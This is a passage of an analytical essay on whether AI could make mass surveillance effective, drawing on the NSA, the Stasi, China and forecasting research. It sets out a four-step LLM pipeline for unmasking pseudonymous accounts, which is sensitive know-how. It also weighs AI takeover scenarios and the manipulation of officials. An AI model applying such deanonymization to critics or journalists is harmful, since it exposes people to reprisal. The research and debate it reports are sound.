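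Defenders of the programme argued that it could have prevented the September 11 attacks. Early in 2000, the future hijacker Khalid al-Mihdhar made calls from San Diego to an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen. The NSA listened to the calls but didn't have the number they came from, so it didn't know that Mihdhar was in the United States. The Board replied that the agency had the safe house's number and could have asked American telephone companies who was calling it.

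Rachel Brand, one of two Board members who opposed closing the programme, argued that a preventive tool can be worth having before it has stopped anything, because analysts may one day need years of records within minutes. The majority pointed out that the programme had given no warning of three attempted attacks: the New York subway plot of 2009, the Christmas Day bomb and a car bomb in Times Square.

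Three misses are weak evidence about a tool's usefulness. A system with a 50% chance of catching each plot would miss all three one time in eight, and one with a 20% chance would do so about half the time. The misses count heavily against near-omniscience but are compatible with a modest benefit. The programme was also a narrow test of what call records can reveal, because its searches could only reach people connected, directly or indirectly, to a seed. An AI that could search all the records for patterns might find plotters without such a connection, but because plotters are rare, it would also raise many false alarms.

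In 2015, Congress replaced bulk collection with a system in which the telephone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those within two hops of an approved number. The agency still received more than 151 million records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, including duplicates, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's 2020 review. The 2018 records covered more than 19 million phone numbers.

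The NSA's call records program under the USA Freedom Act, which replaced its bulk collection of phone records, cost about $100 million over four years and led to 15 intelligence reports. Only two of them gave the FBI information it didn't already have. The FBI vetted someone after one report but took no further action, and it opened a foreign intelligence investigation after the other. The NSA also found that companies were sending it records it had no right to receive. It deleted three years of data in 2018 and shut the program down early in 2019.

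### Surveillance that starts with a person

The NSA had much better results under Section 702, a law that lets it collect the emails and calls of particular foreigners abroad. In the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014), the same five members counted about 30 cases in which this surveillance first alerted the government to an unknown terrorist or plot, and about 20 more in which it helped an existing investigation. The cases led to well over 100 arrests, and most began with close surveillance of one person whom the government already had reason to suspect.

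In September 2009, the NSA was monitoring the email address of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States wrote to ask urgently how to mix the ingredients of an explosive. The FBI identified the writer as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him as he drove to New York. Zazi found out about the surveillance, abandoned his plan to bomb the subway and flew home, where agents arrested him a week later. The bulk telephone records produced one concrete result in this case, a previously unknown number for an accomplice the FBI already knew about.

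The comparison is somewhat unfair to the telephone records programme, because an email asking about explosives is much better evidence of intent than a list of calls. The content of the messages may therefore have mattered as much as the choice of targets. The agencies also supplied most of the examples, and many are still secret. Still, the results fit Dahl's finding that officials usually stop plots with precise information about particular people. Zazi's email was useful only because the NSA was already watching the courier, whose address British police had reportedly found during an investigation earlier that year.

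Targeted surveillance can still be very large. The NSA had 89,138 targets in 2013, and by 2011 it was already collecting more than 250 million internet communications a year. That is far more than its analysts could read carefully, but an AI could read all of them. It could also follow up every contact of every target, whereas analysts have to choose which ones to pursue. If the number of targets then grew from about 90,000 to tens of millions, the difference between targeted and mass surveillance would largely disappear, because there would be little prior reason to suspect most of the people being watched.

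### Fusion centres

The United States also tried to fix the poor information sharing that the 9/11 Commission had criticised. From 2003, states and cities set up fusion centres, where local police and federal officials share intelligence and analyse reports of suspicious activity. The Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012) reported that a two-year Senate inquiry had found that the centres had done little to combat terrorism and had threatened civil liberties.

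The Senate's investigators read 610 draft reports that officers from the Department of Homeland Security had written at fusion centres over 13 months in 2009 and 2010. The department had cancelled 188 of them, often because they contained nothing useful or risked breaking privacy rules. Of the 386 unclassified reports it published, only 94 had any connection to terrorism, and some of those repeated news stories or information the FBI already had. The investigators found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat. The department's estimates of how much federal money the centres had received ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion.

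Homeland Security officials credited fusion centres with helping to uncover the subway plot. This is doubtful because the FBI was following Zazi as a result of the intercepted email, though a centre may well have helped after the investigation began. Successes against terrorism are so rare that officials had credited email surveillance, telephone records and fusion centres with uncovering this one plot.

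Dansky (2012) reports for the American Civil Liberties Union that the Senate's full Homeland Security Committee rejected its own subcommittee's findings and praised the centres' "significant role in many recent terrorism cases". The department had a point when it called the inquiry out of date, because the reports were more than two years old. The inquiry also didn't try to measure the centres' work on ordinary crime and emergencies.

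Today's AI could probably have removed the duplicates and caught the privacy violations before the reports went to Washington. It could also have compared reports across all the centres. But most of what police officers notice on patrol has nothing to do with terrorism, so the main effect might have been to cut 610 mostly useless reports to a few dozen.

### The Stasi's files

East Germany is the usual example of a state that watched everybody. By 1988, the Stasi had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informers, according to the Stasi Records Archive. The country had about 16 million people, so there was one employee or informer for every 57 inhabitants. Deutsche Welle's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports that the earlier estimate was 174,000 informers, and that a historian estimated that about 620,000 people had been informers over the state's whole existence.

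The surviving Stasi files would fill 111 kilometres of shelves. About 51 kilometres come from the Stasi's central and regional archives, where they were indexed by person, according to the Stasi Records Archive's *About the Archives*. Roughly another 60 kilometres were in the offices of working units when the state collapsed, mostly in no usable order. An index by person lets an officer look up what colleagues have collected on a known person, but it is little help for learning what is changing across the country.

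Much of the Stasi's difficulty came from shortages of labour and equipment. Wolfgang Schmidt, a former lieutenant colonel, told the McClatchy news service in 2013 that his department could tap only 40 phones at a time, so tapping a new one meant giving up another. Reacting to the news of what the NSA could do, he said, "for us, this would have been a dream come true" (quoted in Spiekermann 2014, *The Stasi and the HV A*).

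The Stasi knew the opposition well. In June 1989, it counted about 160 opposition groups with roughly 2,500 active members, and it considered about 60 of those members the hard core. It had about 75 informers for every active member, although most informers were watching other things. Some leaders of the new opposition parties that autumn, such as Wolfgang Schnur and Ibrahim Böhme, turned out to have been informers.

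The Stasi did not learn from any of this that the state was about to collapse. At a meeting on 31 August 1989, its head, Erich Mielke, asked whether an uprising like that of 17 June 1953 was coming. A colonel from the city of Gera assured him that it wasn't, because the Stasi existed to prevent one. On 9 October, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, many times the number of activists the Stasi had counted, and the security forces let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened ten weeks after the August meeting.

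*The Stasi and the Peaceful Revolution of the German Democratic Republic*, a study based on the Stasi's own archives, argues that East Germany collapsed less because the opposition was strong than because the regime could not react. It also finds that violence seemed a serious option until autumn 1989. If the regime's inability to react was the main cause, better surveillance might not have saved it, because it lacked decisions and Soviet support rather than the names of its opponents. The Wall opened on 9 November after a party spokesman, Günter Schabowski, mistakenly told journalists that new travel rules applied immediately, an error that surveillance could not have revealed in advance.

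### China's cameras and the protests of 2022

China has over 600 million surveillance cameras, according to *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, a July 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney on Schneier on Security. Many use AI to recognise faces. Schneier and Penney describe Lao Duan, who lost his job, couldn't repay his loans and was blacklisted. When he visited Beijing, the system recognised him at a major junction and displayed his face, name and identity number on a large electronic billboard, with a message calling him untrustworthy.

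Police in Xinjiang, where most of China's Uyghurs live, use a more intrusive system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It combines medical, location, electricity and communications data with camera footage and records from second-hand car databases. Yet Sania and colleagues found that it selected people for detention using simple rules, not machine learning. The system didn't need to be accurate to do great harm, because officials were willing to detain most of the people it flagged. In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a leaked police bulletin, which reported that the platform had flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two-thirds, to camps that the government called training centres.

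Chinese officials can also stop people from gathering when they know who is likely to come. In June 2022, customers of several rural banks planned to protest in Zhengzhou because they couldn't withdraw their savings. Officials turned the Covid health codes on 1,317 customers' phones red, which barred those customers from transport and public places. The banks had a list of their customers, so identifying likely protesters didn't require any difficult prediction. After a public outcry, the city punished five officials.

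There was no such list in November. On the 24th, a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people, and many Chinese believed that Covid restrictions had kept residents from escaping. Over the next few days, crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and more than a dozen other cities, many holding up blank sheets of paper. Some in Shanghai called on Xi Jinping to resign. These were the most widespread political protests in China since 1989, and they came after almost three years in which the government had tracked people's movements more closely than ever to control the virus. The government dropped most of its Covid restrictions on 7 December, though the virus was already spreading out of control and the economy was suffering.

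The police were much better at finding protesters afterwards. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that a man in his twenties went to a protest in Beijing in a balaclava and goggles, and changed his jacket in bushes when he thought plain-clothes officers were following him. The police phoned the next day and told him his phone had been in the area. Twenty minutes later, three officers were at his door, although he hadn't told them where he lived.

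This kind of search is easy because a mobile phone regularly contacts nearby masts, and people in China must show identification to get a number. The police could get a list of the phones near the protest and their owners' names. The list would include neighbours and passers-by, but checking someone flagged by mistake took the police only a phone call. Officers also stopped people in the street and searched their phones for foreign apps. Human rights groups estimated that police detained more than 100 people, a small share of those who took part. The number of others who received a call or a visit is unknown.

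Moscow's police have used the city's metro cameras in a similar way. The cameras belong to Sfera, a system that the authorities presented as a convenient way to pay fares by facial recognition. Sania and colleagues cite reports that by 2022 police had used Sfera to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Past protesters also said that police had arrested them ahead of public holidays, before any protest had begun. These arrests are a form of prevention, but they rely on a list of past protesters and would miss anyone protesting for the first time.

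Some statistical evidence suggests that such systems reduce protest. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, compared Chinese cities before and after their police bought facial recognition. Police also buy more cameras where they expect trouble, which would distort a simple comparison. Using the weather helps with this problem, because unrest tends to rise in good weather, when people are more willing to go out. Good weather led to less unrest in places where the police had bought more of the technology than in places where they had bought less. The study can't show whether people in those cities had become more content or more careful.

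### What frightened people hide

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for people misrepresenting their views in public because of what others might do to them. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he used the idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including participants. In a 1990 survey he cites, 76% of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise, and 5% said they had expected it.

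Kuran illustrates this with a society of ten people, each of whom will protest once enough others are doing so. In one example, the numbers they need are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The first person protests alone, because everyone else needs at least two others. But if the second person becomes slightly angrier or braver and needs only one other protester, they join the first. Two protesters are enough for the third person to join, three are enough for the fourth, and the protest grows until it includes nine of the ten.

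Before the change, a ruler would have seen one protester and nine loyal citizens, whether or not the nine really were loyal. China had one such protester in Peng Lifa. On 13 October 2022, he hung banners from a bridge in Beijing that demanded an end to lockdowns and the removal of Xi Jinping. The police detained him, but his slogans spread, and six weeks later, in November, crowds in several cities chanted them.

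Surveillance can make the ruler's ignorance worse even when it works as intended. Suppose the second person has become brave enough to join a single protester, but new cameras frighten everyone except the lone protester, so that each of the other nine needs one more companion than before. The second person now waits for two again, so nobody joins, and the cameras have prevented a revolution. But if a fire or a bank failure later makes those nine people as bold as they were before the cameras, the street will fill, and watching it will have given the ruler no warning.

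Survey data suggest that many Chinese citizens hide their opposition to the government. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) used list experiments, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. Comparing answers to lists with and without a sensitive statement gives an estimate of how many people agree with it, without revealing any individual's view. When asked directly, over 90% of Chinese citizens usually say they support the government. In the list experiments, support was between 50% and 70%, and the researchers estimated that fear of repression keeps about 40% of citizens from joining protests against the regime.

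An AI that could read private messages would have better evidence than a pollster. It might detect that people had begun to delete drafts or complain in euphemisms, and it could link anonymous accounts to their owners. Users who learned of this would presumably be more careful in private too. Some of the information Kuran's ruler needs may not exist, because many people don't know how many others would have to march before they joined in.

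### What frightened people stop doing

Schneier and Penney worry more about how well surveillance works. They argue that people who feel watched censor themselves and conform, especially when the watching is constant and personal, the rules are unclear, or the watcher has authority. Larry Ellison, then Oracle's chairman and chief technology officer, said approvingly that "citizens will be on their best behavior" under constant recording.

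AI removes the labour that limited earlier surveillance systems. Computers could already store where people went and whom they called, but an analyst had to work out what somebody was doing or what a conversation was about. According to Schneier on Security, AI now does both tasks automatically. The 40-phone limit in Schmidt's department, the Stasi's disorganised shelves and the need to recruit neighbours would not constrain such a system. Ordinary rule-breaking, such as littering or crossing the road in the wrong place, could bring an instant fine.

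Schneier and Penney give the acceptance of same-sex relationships as an example of what might be lost. People had to break the law for decades before enough others came to see nothing wrong with these relationships. If the police had caught and punished everyone involved, the public might never have changed its mind.

It is hard to measure what surveillance stops people from doing. Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism fell by roughly 20 to 30% after Snowden's revelations, although interest was probably also fading after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch (2021) found longer-lasting damage in East Germany. Long after the Stasi had gone, people in areas where it had used more informers trusted strangers less, voted less and earned less.

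Kuran would agree that fear silences people. He differs from Schneier and Penney mainly in what he expects to happen next, and events partly support both sides. East Germans kept quiet for decades, which was most of what their rulers wanted, but the silence then ended within weeks. The Chinese protesters of 2022 came despite knowing about the cameras, but many covered their faces, and the blank sheets of paper they held up were a form of self-censorship.

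A ruler may also care less about being surprised than Kuran's argument suggests. The Chinese police probably didn't need to know in advance who would protest in Beijing on Sunday, because by Monday they were phoning people who had. Each call also gave someone a reason to stay at home next time. An agency looking for a bomber has to find him before he attacks, but a government can punish its critics after they act. A system that failed to foresee a single attack in seven years could therefore still be very useful to such a government. The NSA's records would have shown within minutes whom any journalist had been calling. The Board saw no evidence that the agency had misused the records in this way, but it considered the danger more than theoretical because American officials had abused personal information in the twentieth century.

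## Experiments on searching and linking large amounts of data

The Stasi, the NSA and Aman all collected more than their staff could take in, and they might have judged better if they had read everything. Psychologists have tested a small version of this idea by giving experts more and more facts about the same question and checking whether their answers improved.

### Handicappers and clinicians

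The psychologist Paul Slovic described the best-known of these experiments, on predicting horse races, in a 1973 talk to investment researchers, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*. The Center for the Study of Intelligence's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter of Heuer's book on intelligence analysis, gives the design. Slovic showed eight expert handicappers (people who predict races from past results) a list of 88 facts, such as the jockey's record and the weight the horse would carry. Each handicapper chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 facts they would most like to have. They then predicted 40 real races, with the names removed, first with 5 facts per horse, then with 10, 20 and 40, and stated their confidence each time.

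According to *Additional information*, a textbook chapter, the handicappers picked the winner of ten-horse races 17% of the time when they had five facts, and expected to be right 19% of the time. With 40 facts they still picked 17% of the winners, but their confidence had risen to over 30%. Three of the eight got worse with more facts, two got better and three stayed about the same. *Study of Horse Handicappers* (2020), a blog post that reproduces part of the talk, adds that when the handicappers judged a race a second time, they contradicted their first ranking more often if they had more facts.

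Stuart Oskamp had found much the same in 1965 with 32 judges: eight clinical psychologists, 18 graduate students and six undergraduates. They read one man's case history in four parts, and after each part answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him. Guessing would have scored 20%. Their accuracy rose from 26% after the first part to 28% after the last, while their confidence rose from 33% to 53%.

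Both studies were small. Slovic's handicappers made 320 predictions at each level of information, which gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, so he could easily have missed a slight improvement. Oskamp used only one patient's file, and another might have been more informative.

The finding about confidence has held up well. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which more information raised confidence more than accuracy. The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011) describes one of them, in which experts on American college football predicted games first from 6 statistics per team and eventually from 30. *The illusion of knowledge* (2007) reports that sports fans who bet real money earned less when they knew the teams' names, though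 they believed the names helped.

| Study | Information | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oskamp, 1965 | One part of a case history, then all four | 26% to 28% | 33% to 53% |
| Slovic, 1973 | 5 facts per horse, then 40 | 17% to 17% | 19% to over 30% |
| Tsai and colleagues, 2008 | 6 statistics per team, then 30 | 63% to 67% | 68% to 79% |

The finding that accuracy hardly improves is less general. In the three studies of *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, people who gathered more information made better estimates if the information helped predict the answer. Heuer also warned against taking the experiments at face value, because extra facts sometimes help and contradictory ones can lower an analyst's confidence.

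Whether an AI could have done better than the handicappers depends on why they failed to improve. They had picked their best five facts first, so the other 35 may have contained little that was new, in which case no reader could have done much better. Alternatively, the extra facts may have been useful but people couldn't combine them, in which case an AI might. Tsai and colleagues favour the second explanation for their own results, and blame limits on human thinking that people fail to allow for.

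Heuer's chapter supports them on this. A simple formula fitted to experts' past decisions describes those decisions better than the experts can, although the experts believe they weigh many factors. Heuer also rejects the popular comparison of intelligence to a mosaic that becomes clear once enough pieces are in place. Analysts usually form a picture first and then select pieces to fit it, as Aman did in 1973.

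### AI models and very long inputs

An AI language model reads its input as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Several leading models now accept about a million tokens, or very roughly 750,000 words. Since 2023, researchers have commonly tested such models by hiding one odd fact in a long text and asking the model to find it. *SCOUT* (2026) reports that leading models are now nearly perfect at this, and that the difficulty is now in combining evidence from different parts of the text.

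In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) gave eight models descriptions of scientific papers and their references, mixed with filler such as computer code, essays and encyclopedia articles, up to 200,000 tokens in all. Some questions asked whether a chain of citations connected two papers, which is much like asking whether a chain of phone calls connects two suspects. Others asked the model to choose the connected paper from a list, or to count every paper connected to a given one. The papers at the core of each question were newer than the models' training data, so the models were unlikely to have memorized the answers.

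Accuracy fell as the chains got longer. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 83 to 87% of questions correctly on chains of up to 16 papers, but only 59% on chains of 32. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and three Qwen models fell from about 65% with four papers to 34 to 42% with 16 or more. About a third of the questions involved counting, and these four models got none of those right, so they must have answered nearly all the others correctly on the shortest chains. The accuracy on short chains is encouraging for a watcher, because few of the missed connections in the September 11 case would have needed a chain of more than three or four links.

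The weaker models mostly failed by giving up. GPT-5.6 Luna found only 32% of the real connections but never reported a false one. When Tran and Saparov added a fifth option, "none of these", to multiple-choice questions that always had a right answer, Luna's score fell from 68% to 14%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash still scored 97%. This kind of error would be dangerous for an intelligence agency. The NSA's telephone records, for example, were sometimes useful because they showed that a suspect had no American contacts, which a search that stops early cannot show.

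The amount of filler mattered less. When it grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 71% to 60%, but with so few questions, the drop could be due to chance. The kind of filler also made no clear difference, though Linux code is easy to ignore. The car-bomb warnings in Beirut were much harder to ignore because they looked genuine. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) cites studies in which misleading passages on a related subject noticeably lowered accuracy.

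In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that length mattered more. They tested 26 models on a wider range of tasks. When they extended the tests from 128,000 tokens to a million, overall scores fell by an average of 24%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest drop, at 8.5%. On a task that involved finding eight linked items in the text, GPT-5.2's score fell from 88 to 47 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 85 to 50. However, the test cut out the middle of any input that was too long for a model, so part of the average drop comes from some models not receiving the full text.

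Models also miss evidence in the text they are given. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that three models made least use of evidence near the middle of the text, even in inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), the scores of 11 models fell by an average of 24 percentage points as inputs grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, with the largest drop on tasks that required combining facts from several documents. One model, GLM 4.6, invented answers to nearly three-quarters of the questions about things that didn't exist. Users therefore can't correct for missed evidence just by distrusting negative answers, because some models also give false positive ones.

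Slovic added facts that experts considered relevant and measured the experts' confidence, whereas most of these AI tests add irrelevant text and measure only accuracy. The tests show that AI models have also used extra material badly, though probably for different reasons. Stronger models have appeared since, and people searching a large archive don't have to put it all into one prompt. An AI could read the documents one at a time and record the links in a table. An ordinary program can then follow a chain of any length through the table without error, as the NSA's software did with phone calls.

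### Finding the owner of an anonymous account

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) divided the work in a similar way. It examined whether AI could identify the person behind a pseudonymous online account using only what that person had written.

To check the answers, the researchers needed people whose identities they already knew, so they found 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. An AI model summarised each user's posts, with names, web addresses and other direct identifiers removed. The researchers then gave each summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 people and named the wrong person 25 times, a recall of 67% and a precision of 90%. In nearly all the other cases it declined to answer.

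Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so a government could investigate a million accounts for $1 million to $4 million. A human might need hours for each account. Lermen and colleagues point out that the AI used the same clues a skilled investigator would recognise, and that the main change is the cost.

The agent's web searches made it hard to tell how much the AI itself contributed, so the researchers also built a system that searched a fixed set of accounts. Its task was to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. It worked in four steps:

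1. To extract clues, a language model read each user's posts and wrote a short profile of the person, covering details such as work and interests.
2. To search, the system turned every profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then picked the 100 accounts closest to each LinkedIn profile.
3. To reason, a cheap model chose the likeliest of the 100 or rejected them all, and a stronger model compared the chosen account with the LinkedIn profile in detail.
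4. To calibrate, the stronger model gave a confidence score. The researchers could then accept only matches above a certain score, and raise or lower that score to trade recall against precision.

No model had to read 89,000 accounts at once, so the weakness with long inputs hardly mattered.

At 99% precision, the system found 45.1% of the people, with about 445 correct matches and four or five wrong ones. An older method found 0.1%, or one person. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov developed it to link anonymous Netflix ratings to named film reviewers. It compares data in fixed categories, such as employers and cities, and can extract little information from an offhand remark in a comment. The embedding search alone reached 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from the models' reasoning about the shortlist.

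The 45.1% recall figure is less stable than it looks, because four or five confident mistakes determine where the 99% precision threshold falls. In another part of the paper, which varies the number of candidates, recall at 99% precision is only 33% with 89,000 candidates. At 90% precision, recall is nearly the same in both parts, at 54% and 55%.

Unlike the handicappers, the system did better when it had more facts. In another test, the researchers split each person's Reddit posts into two sets, one from the main film forum and one from several smaller ones, and had the system match the sets as if they came from different accounts, using only the films discussed. At 90% precision, it matched 3% of people whose two sets had one film in common and 48% of those with ten or more, since each shared film was further evidence that the same person had written both.

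### How far the results carry over

The people in these tests were easier to identify than most. Somebody who links to their LinkedIn page has little reason to hide, and probably reveals more in their posts than someone trying to stay anonymous. Splitting one Reddit user into two artificial accounts also makes the task easier, since people may write differently on an account they want to keep secret. The models may also have seen some of the Hacker News and Reddit posts in training. Lermen and colleagues argue that memorization can't explain all of the results, because the models did better when they spent longer reasoning.

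The researchers concede that their recall may be too high, but argue that a careful attacker would make no more wrong guesses about ordinary users. Even if that is true, precision could fall. If the agent had correctly identified half as many Hacker News users and made the same 25 mistakes, its precision would have been 82% instead of 90%.

The researchers also tried the agent on people who really were anonymous. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, with identifying details partly removed. The agent tried to identify 33 of them and named 11. The researchers had to check these matches by hand and judged nine to be correct, but couldn't be certain. For ethical reasons they have not released their code or processed data, which makes their results harder for others to verify.

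A government would have far more than 89,000 accounts to search. To estimate recall in a larger search, the researchers ran another test in which they split each Reddit user's comments into two sets at least a year apart. They measured recall with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates and extended the trend in a straight line. At a million candidates, the line gives about 35% recall at 90% precision. The same method gives 45% for LinkedIn profiles. Both estimates are rough, especially the Reddit one, which is for a group a hundred times larger than the largest tested.

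Recall falls slowly as the pool grows because one more fact that is true of one person in ten is enough, on average, to cut a pool ten times larger back to its original size. In the LinkedIn test, each tenfold increase reduced recall by about nine percentage points.

In the experiments so far, everyone the system looked for was in the pool. In practice, many anonymous authors won't be, and the system should name nobody. Lermen and colleagues tested a simpler version of the system on 5,000 Reddit profiles that had a match and 5,000 that didn't, and calculated how it would perform as matches became rarer. Even if only one search in 10,000 had a match, recall was still about 9% at 90% precision. In a million searches, the system would correctly name about nine of the 100 people who had a match, and would name one person wrongly.

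This result is consistent with Bayes' rule, even though the rarity of plotters left the imaginary search for them with a precision of 1%. The system stays precise by giving no answer in nearly every case, so it misses 91 of the 100 people.

The calculation also needs a false-alarm rate of about one in a million, which is too low to measure with 5,000 profiles. It works only if the system, at its strictest setting, made no false match for any of them. Even then, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,700. At that rate, a million searches would produce nine right names and nearly 600 wrong ones. The researchers themselves offer the result as grounds for a conjecture about harder, real-world searches.

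### Why a person is easier to find than an intention

Rarity should still be less of a problem when the aim is to identify someone. Lermen and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, date of birth and gender together are enough to single out 87% of Americans. An average American postcode has roughly 8,000 residents. There are about 29,000 possible dates of birth for people up to the age of 80, or 58,000 combinations of birth date and gender, so most residents share theirs with nobody else in their postcode. Another team found that four places and times were enough to single out 95% of people in a set of mobile phone records.

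Small facts are this powerful because their effects multiply. Suppose an anonymous author mentions being a vet, living in Leeds, keeping bees, having twins and singing in a choir. If each fact is true of one person in 100, and the facts are independent, all five are true of one person in 10 billion. Contradictions also help, because they rule out candidates, such as anyone who has never lived in Leeds.

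In theory, evidence of a plot can multiply in the same way. In the earlier example, one person in 100,000 was a plotter. If five independent facts were true of someone, and each was ten times as common among plotters as among other people, the odds that this person was a plotter would rise to about even.

Five such facts are much harder to find for bombers. Buying fertiliser, hiring a van and complaining angrily about the government might each be more common among bombers, but they aren't independent, since an innocent farmer may well do all three. Plotters also differ from one another. Many bombers have never bought fertiliser, so a search can't rule out everyone who hasn't, whereas a search for a vet in Leeds can rule out everyone who lives elsewhere.

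A watcher would also struggle to learn which facts matter. The matching system could learn from thousands of accounts whose owners were known, and its confidence scores were informative only because the researchers could check them against the right answers. There are far fewer known plotters to learn from. Human analysts have a similar problem, according to Heuer's chapter, because they seldom get systematic feedback and often can't tell whether they were right for the right reasons. An AI that judged intentions without such feedback could become overconfident, as the handicappers did.

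The chapter also distinguishes between two kinds of analysis. Some questions, such as whether an army division is ready for combat, have agreed rules for answering them, so the quality of the answer depends mostly on the data. The answers to others depend at least as much on the analyst's assumptions about how people behave. Linking two accounts is close to the first kind. Deciding what Sinwar meant to do with the Jericho Wall plan was the second kind, and more data of the same sort would not have changed that.

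Identity is also more stable than intention. The system could match Reddit users across a gap of a year because most people keep the same profession, home town and hobbies for longer than that. A person who intends to attack somebody may have formed that intention after writing most of their posts.

Some people state their intentions, as Zazi almost did when he emailed a courier about explosives. If somebody announces an attack from an anonymous account, the post is evidence of intent, and a matching system may identify who wrote it. This would help the police mainly with plotters who reveal their plans.

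A ruler who wants to silence critics has an easier task, because an anonymous post attacking the government is itself the offence. The ruler only has to identify the author, not infer a hidden intention. Lermen and colleagues list the surveillance of dissidents and journalists among the dangers of their method. They doubt that AI companies could reliably block it, since each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking, and a government with its own model wouldn't need a company's permission.

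## Predicting people and events: chaos theory and forecasting tests

A search for an anonymous author fails only if the evidence or the searcher isn't good enough, because the author already exists. A forecast can also fail because the outcome depends on differences too small for anyone to measure. Chaos theory studies systems in which such differences grow exponentially, so it provides one of the few arguments for limits on prediction that would apply to any intelligence.

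### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, writing for the research group AI Impacts in 2023, argued that there is little room to outperform humans when a task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, or so hard that nobody could do it well. The group's *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives noughts and crosses as an example of an easy task and pinball as an impossible one. Chess lies in between, and machines have beaten the best humans at it since 1997.

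Heninger (2023) works through a simplified game of pinball. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball bounces between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm and a distance L of 5 cm from the next. Suppose the ball starts slightly to one side of where the player thinks it is, by a distance ε. Because the disk is curved, the ball hits a spot where the surface faces a slightly different way. The angle there differs by at least ε/R, and the reflection doubles the difference. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, it is off course by at least

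(2L/R) × ε = 5ε.

An initial error of ε grows to at least 5ᴺε after N bounces. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the diameter of an atom, reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the middle of one might miss it.

Better instruments help only a little. A camera accurate to a ten-thousandth of a millimetre would let us predict the ball's path for about eight bounces. Making it a thousand times more accurate, to about the size of an atom, would add only about four more, because each extra bounce requires five times the precision. More thought doesn't help, since the geometry is simple enough for a ruler and compass.

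Twelve bounces is probably a little low as an absolute limit. Heninger argues that quantum mechanics rules out positioning the ball more precisely than the width of an atom, but for a steel ball of about 80 grams, the uncertainty principle allows roughly ten million times finer precision. The roughness of the ball and disks is a more serious obstacle at that scale, because their surfaces are made of atoms. Even a player who overcame this could predict only about ten more bounces.

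The limit also applies only to the ball's exact path. As AI Impacts acknowledges, the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its details aren't. Someone who can't predict the ball's path may still know how long it usually stays between the disks. In some systems, though, the statistics also change unpredictably.

AI Impacts applies the argument to the human brain. Individual neurons and small neural networks can behave chaotically, and errors in predicting them typically grow in less than a second. If whole brains work like this, even the best physically possible copy of a person's brain would stop matching the original almost immediately. In that case, a superintelligence couldn't test thousands of sentences on a simulated official and pick one certain to work.

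This is a good objection to stories in which an AI changes somebody's tone of voice to set off a long chain of events that ends in its takeover. It is a weaker objection to ordinary manipulation. An official might have different passing thoughts each time someone offered a large bribe, and still accept it every time. Fraudsters manipulate people successfully without simulating their neurons. AI Impacts itself grants that some human behaviour is plainly predictable, and it isn't known how much chaos in single neurons affects a person's decisions.

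### Barak and Edelman on long-range strategy

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman doubt that an AI with its own long-term goals would overpower humanity, even if it were far better than people at processing information. Barak later warned about AI-run surveillance.

Barak and Edelman argue that a forecaster's advantage depends on how far ahead they are predicting. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple one for the next few days, but further ahead both do little better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman expect much the same in business and politics, because both involve many people who are hard to predict. A plan that depends on a long series of moves and countermoves would then be little better than a good rule of thumb.

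Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. Engineering work can be tested as soon as it is finished, so both firms would benefit from superhuman engineers. A ten-year strategy can't be tested that way, and they think an AI chief executive would have a much smaller advantage, if any. An AI trying to take over would similarly face people with powerful short-term AI of their own.

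As evidence, they cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance tests, on a scale where the average is about 5. Doctors averaged 7.4, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees 6.7, members of parliament 6.4 and mayors 6.2. If raw intelligence were the key to long-range decisions, they argue, the people who make those decisions should have the highest scores.

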